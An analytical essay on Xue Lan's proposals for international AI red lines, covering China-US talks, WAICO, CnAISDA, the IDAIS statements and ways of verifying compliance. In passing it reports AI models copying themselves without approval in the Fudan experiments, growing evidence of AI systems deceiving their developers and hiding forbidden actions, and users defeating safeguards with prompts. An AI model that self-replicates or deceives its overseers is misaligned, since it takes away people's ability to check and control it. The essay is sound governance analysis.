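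Su and Jia also argue that nuclear regulators understand the danger even if they do not always know where it lies, while nobody can reliably predict what dangers AI will pose or where they will arise. The nuclear powers could compete and still cooperate against proliferation because their rivalry had a clear bottom line, but Su and Jia find no agreed bottom line for AI. They add that crises such as the Cuban missile crisis pushed governments towards nuclear controls, and that AI had produced no comparable crisis. Finally, limits that resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty might encourage countries that are behind to rush ahead before the rules become fixed.

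Su and Jia favour cooperation through flexible arrangements among many parties. Their argument counts most against the fifth premise, because a short list is hard to agree on if nobody agrees where the bottom line is. But in November 2024, Xi and President Biden declared that AI should not control nuclear weapons, a limit MIRI includes in its compilation. Their declaration is the best evidence for the premise, since they accepted this limit without first settling general rules for AI.

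It was also an easy promise to make, since neither leader had much reason to give a machine control of his arsenal. But its exact scope is unsettled. An analysis from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and proposes that the two sides identify "mutually acceptable red lines" for its use there. A one-sentence commitment may be easy to agree to because it leaves most of the negotiation for later.

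### American reluctance and Xue as a messenger

Xue has voiced doubts about Washington. In his People's Daily interview he said there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present". He was answering a question about which countries besides China had issued high-level declarations on AI or taken comparable action, so he was not ruling out an agreement. The Chinese and American presidents had agreed in May to start an official dialogue on AI. Xue concluded that American inaction made China's leadership all the more important, but this does not follow for red lines, because in the numerical example a state that respects a line alone gets 0. China could lead by proposing lines and opening its laboratories to inspection, but it would have little reason to bind itself indefinitely while its main rival did not.

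Americans may also discount the message because of who delivers it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls Xue "an important external adviser" to the State Council, China's cabinet. *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, Stoll's article in the conservative Daily Wire, presented the speakers from China as closely linked to the Communist Party. The Washington Post published an editorial against Sanders's "AI cooperation fantasy", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat was letting any other nation set the global standard. But hostility to Chinese advocates of cooperation evidently does not rule out cooperation. Within weeks, Bessent counted planned talks with China on AI protocols among the main achievements of President Trump's visit to Beijing, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*.

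Xue is more than a spokesman for China. In a speech in April 2024, translated by Geopolitechs, he told a Chinese audience that many of the country's language models were repackaged foreign ones and that the gap with the United States had widened. Still, some of his premises serve Chinese interests more than others do. The American policy of tightly guarding selected technologies is known as "small yard, high fence", and Xue complained in the same speech that the United States had banned sales of advanced chips to China. The idea of a race helps to justify such bans. A sceptical American could therefore accept that dangers cross borders and still suspect that the attack on the race narrative is partly about chips. Washington would be more likely to accept red lines if Xue kept them separate from that dispute, but the remedies he proposed in 2024 combined the two.

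### Fixed lines and moving boundaries

Xue proposed three shifts in domestic AI regulation in March 2026, according to the China Development Research Foundation. He called for "dynamic boundary management" of AI agents, and wanted regulators to move from the security of content to the security of behaviour, and from preventing single risks to making interaction trustworthy. He said agents can go wrong in reasoning, execution, perception or memory, and that people must be able to verify and trace what agents do and to intervene.

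The move from content to behaviour brings Xue closer to the Beijing statement, whose red lines mostly concern what AI systems do or can do. It would also help with the problem Colville describes. Dynamic boundaries are harder to reconcile with fixed red lines.

Xue's exception for clear danger may reconcile the two, although this is an inference. On this reading, regulators could change an agent's permissions every month, but no change could allow it to copy itself to machines without approval. In the layers of Chinese regulation that he described to Sanders, principles and basic laws could contain the few fixed prohibitions, while the measures for each technology changed.

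However, the exception applies only when a danger is clear, and loss of control is among the hardest risks to predict. Regulators who wait until the danger is clear may act too late. If they are also allowed to act when a catastrophe is only plausible, the exception can include red lines, but it then covers much more than Xue's wording suggests.

Boundaries are also harder to move between states than at home, where one authority can redraw them and announce the change. If a government relaxes its reading of an international line, a rival cannot easily tell whether the government is adapting to new technology or cheating, and the trust that restraint depends on may collapse. Both sides would therefore have to approve every revision, which is slow, so international red lines would have to be few and worded to last, and agile governance would have to operate within them.

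## Who would set, check and enforce the lines

If both sides must approve every change to an international red line, they need somewhere to negotiate and a way to check whether either has crossed it. Xue does not think any existing body can provide both. In his October 2026 essay on global AI governance, he wrote that the world had moved during the year from forming consensus to building institutions, and that countries now argue over who defines the rules and how to carry them out. The essay uses only the term "bottom lines", so applying his scheme to red lines is an inference.

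### A missing middle layer

Xue counts UN processes, AI summits, regional rules and industry self-regulation as parts of the regime complex. The UN has legitimacy but struggles to carry out decisions. The summits produce non-binding agendas, and companies that regulate themselves can adapt quickly but do not answer to the public. He thinks the system lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to act, and adds that the growing number of bodies has made this worse.

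The New Delhi summit of February 2026 fits his description. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration with no concrete commitments. Xue also points to the European Union, which postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until late 2027. He concludes that most economies retreat when regulation threatens their competitiveness, which gives reason to doubt that governments would enforce red lines. But the delay he cites does not affect the Act's outright bans, so short prohibitions may survive commercial pressure better than long lists of duties.

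Xue would have the UN concentrate on tasks such as building capacity, the International Organization for Standardization and national research institutes handle standards and tests, and governments settle sensitive matters in bilateral or small-group talks. He warns that dividing the work this way will deepen fragmentation unless somebody designs "interface rules" between the layers, for example to set out how a bargain between great powers becomes a multilateral rule.

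A ban on AI systems copying themselves, for example, would depend heavily on how these institutions work together. The US and China might agree on the wording. A standards body would then have to write the test and decide how much help a system may receive during it, and the UN would have to persuade other countries to accept a rule they had no part in making. A test that was easier to pass than the wording implied would weaken the ban without a vote.

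### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies for AI, an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 July 2026. The panel could advise governments on which limits are clear enough to test, and the dialogue could gather support for those limits.

At a consultation on the dialogue in March, Xue called it "both timely and important" and asked for national and regional approaches that work together, according to I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026). In the People's Daily interview that Pekingnology translated, he said his main reason for valuing the UN is that, with 193 member states, it has convening power and legitimacy, and a country that refuses to carry out a UN measure will face moral condemnation.

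Condemnation is a weak penalty for a state that expects AI to give it a lasting advantage. The UN has other limits too. In October Xue wrote that it is good at hearing all sides but lacks the resources to put decisions into practice, and he doubted that its strict procedures could cope with such a fast-moving technology. He counted the Geneva meeting among the year's milestones but did not say that any limit on AI was agreed there.

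### WAICO

Xue sees WAICO as an important step towards the missing middle layer. China proposed the organisation at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2025, when its details and timetable were still vague, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It opened in Shanghai a year later with 29 founding members, and Xue counted eight more by October. He told People's Daily that it was "a complete misconception" to think WAICO might replace the UN. He sees it as complementing the UN by turning ideas into concrete action.

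He suggested starting with two tasks. The first is a technical framework under which countries recognise one another's safety tests. He thinks this subject has the widest agreement and manageable political risks. The second is large-scale training in the use of open-source models, building on the popularity of Chinese ones. He also wanted WAICO's first working groups to take up the shared concerns listed in his essay, such as loss of control. Of his proposals, this one comes closest to placing the Beijing red lines within an institution, although the groups would only align tests and standards.

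The two tasks could also conflict. Some of the models that copied themselves in the Fudan experiments were open, so an organisation that promotes open models would need to test them well before helping to spread them.

WAICO's membership is a larger weakness. Most of its founders come from the Global South, while Xue thinks that perhaps only China and the United States can develop the largest models. Unless the United States joins, WAICO's rules could reach at most one of those two countries, and it looks unlikely to join for now. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) reports that some in American policy circles see WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains. Beijing has also sought support from foreign executives, but they cannot bring their governments in. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with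 Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) records that in October Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang welcomed the backing of a Tsinghua advisory board chaired by Tim Cook.

### CnAISDA

Countries will recognise one another's tests only if they trust the testers. Britain and the United States have government institutes that examine advanced models. Xue presented CnAISDA as China's counterpart to these institutes at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), he described it as a network bringing together China's leading expertise in AI development and safety. Its eight founding members include Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

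CnAISDA is only partly comparable to the foreign institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models itself. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Several members do test models, including for whether they could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals, though Singer and colleagues could not always judge the quality of these tests. Foreign regulators can therefore use CnAISDA to reach Chinese testers, but it has no evident power to stop a Chinese company from releasing a model.

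CnAISDA has since moved a little closer to domestic work. At a meeting it hosted in Shanghai in July 2025, CAICT and other members published a framework of safety commitments for Chinese companies, according to the technology news site IT之家. The framework added the prevention of frontier risks to an earlier set of pledges, and CAICT said it would follow up with disclosure and testing. The commitments are voluntary, so breaking one is not in itself illegal.

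In October, Xue complained that safety institutes have divided along political lines. He described the international network of AI safety institutes as exclusive and noted that India was planning a separate one for the Global South. Each system has its own methods, so nobody can check one country's assessment of a model against another's.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Xue wrote that agreements between great powers often become the foundation of global governance, and he credits only the United States and China with a full set of AI technologies. If the two countries agreed on a red line, they could apply it to most of the developers able to cross it. In May 2026, they agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI after a two-year gap in official talks.

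Progress since then has been slow. Pekingnology reported that the first round was due in mid-September. On 3 September Xiao wrote that Beijing had not yet published a clear agenda, which left Washington to shape much of the discussion. Xue's essay of 8 October still describes the first round as upcoming, and he expected the two presidents to discuss AI at a meeting soon afterwards. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published result from the dialogue and no sign of an agreed red line.

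Xue expected the first round to prioritize a system for the two governments to notify each other of risks from frontier models. He called this technical and non-political, and thought it could create basic trust. The system would forbid nothing, but the governments would have to define what they must report. If they decided that a model copying itself without approval had to be reported, they could later use the same definition in a ban. But each side would depend on the other's honesty, since a government could choose to report only the incidents it could not hide.

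Xiao goes further towards red lines than Xue. She suggests that the two countries explore voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities that use AI, and that they name categories of critical infrastructure to protect. She would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, because an AI failure could look like a deliberate attack. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why this might be useful, since an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai reportedly helped to contain OpenAI's agents.

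She also describes how little the United States and China trust each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, while a Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. Governments that suspect each other's software of spying are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to their laboratories.

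### How others could check a red line

The later IDAIS meetings took up this problem. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Xue among the signatories of three statements.

| Meeting | Did Xue sign? | What the signatories proposed on red lines |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | No | Nothing specific |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Yes | Five prohibitions |
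| Venice, September 2024 | Yes | Proof of compliance, and research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Yes | Global red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Unknown | Nothing; they proposed thresholds for testing and delay |

A directory on FAR.AI's site lists Xue only for Beijing and Venice. It also omits Hinton's and Yao's Shanghai signatures, so Xue's missing Shanghai entry does not show that he attended that meeting without signing.

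In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice signatories explained how a developer would show that it was staying behind a red line. Regulators would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model might be close to crossing the line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above them would give its national authority a safety case, which the state could require independent experts to approve before any further training or release. Monitoring would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

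Each country would police its own developers. An international body would bring the national authorities together and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, such as registering models. Later it could set standards for verification and use access to markets as an incentive, as the Beijing signatories had proposed. The Venice signatories also wanted countries to recognise one another's safety frameworks, and Xue later proposed a similar idea as an early task for WAICO.

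This would reassure a rival only if the rival could verify the national authority's claims. The Venice signatories named three verification methods and called for international funds to develop them.

- **Audits.** Independent inspectors would examine a developer's staff, systems and records. They could discover how a company uses a model internally, but they would also see commercial and perhaps military secrets.
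- **Software.** Audit trails would record what a developer or system did. They help only if nobody can alter or switch off the record.
- **Hardware.** Mechanisms on AI chips might confirm, for instance, that a training run was as large as the developer had declared. Like a computing-power threshold, they would miss small models.

Penalties deter a state only if violations are likely enough to be detected, and none of these methods has been shown to make detection that likely between rival states. The Venice signatories presented them as subjects for research, and interest has grown since. In Fudan University's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026), the policy researcher, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, called verification a key issue in AI governance, at a time when progress on binding rules for companies was slowing.

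Proving compliance may be harder still. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, says developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay behind a red line. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough to give such a guarantee, and determined users keep finding prompts that defeat the safeguards. The article proposes that regulators demand proof anyway, as nuclear regulators do, and make developers redesign any system that fails. But if regulators applied that standard strictly, they might have to stop most of today's leading models, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept. A looser standard would be easier to agree on but would leave more doubt about whether a red line had been crossed.

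The Shanghai signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The Beijing statement had mostly banned abilities rather than actions. The Shanghai signatories also worried about growing evidence that AI systems deceive their developers, since a deceptive system might conceal a forbidden action. Among them were Pan Xudong of the Fudan group, Wei Kai of CAICT and Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who would be close to the work of checking.

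The London signatories concentrated on criminals and terrorists who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and did not mention red lines. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They wanted a legal compact, firmer than a voluntary promise, to fix these thresholds, but accepted that a delay might be temporary. Neither Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) nor Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Xue as a participant, but both name only a few of the scientists present, so he may have attended.

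### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025 two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to reach an international political agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcement. Xue signed, as did Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers left the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats, so by signing Xue supported the method and the deadline but did not commit himself to a particular list.

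The organisers proposed three levels of enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance. They thought the international network of AI safety institutes was well placed to help, although this seems to be the network that Xue criticised as exclusive a year later. The organisers note that these details may not reflect every signatory's views.

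Their timetable was more modest than the demand. They hoped states would endorse some initial red lines in New Delhi in February 2026 and the Geneva dialogue would produce a clearer list in July. By the end of the year, a UN resolution or a group of willing ministers would invite or launch negotiations. Even if every step had succeeded, states would only have been starting treaty talks at the end of 2026, with nothing yet to enforce.

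The first step failed, since the New Delhi declaration contained no concrete commitments. But the campaign held six workshops in six months and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Participants repeatedly named the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. That suggests some agreement on the dangers, but the organisers do not list the United States or China among the participating governments.

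In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, no international agreement on red lines was in sight. Xue mentioned neither the campaign nor the deadline in his October essay. He advised countries to turn what they already agreed on into working mechanisms that others can verify, rather than pursue a perfect plan.
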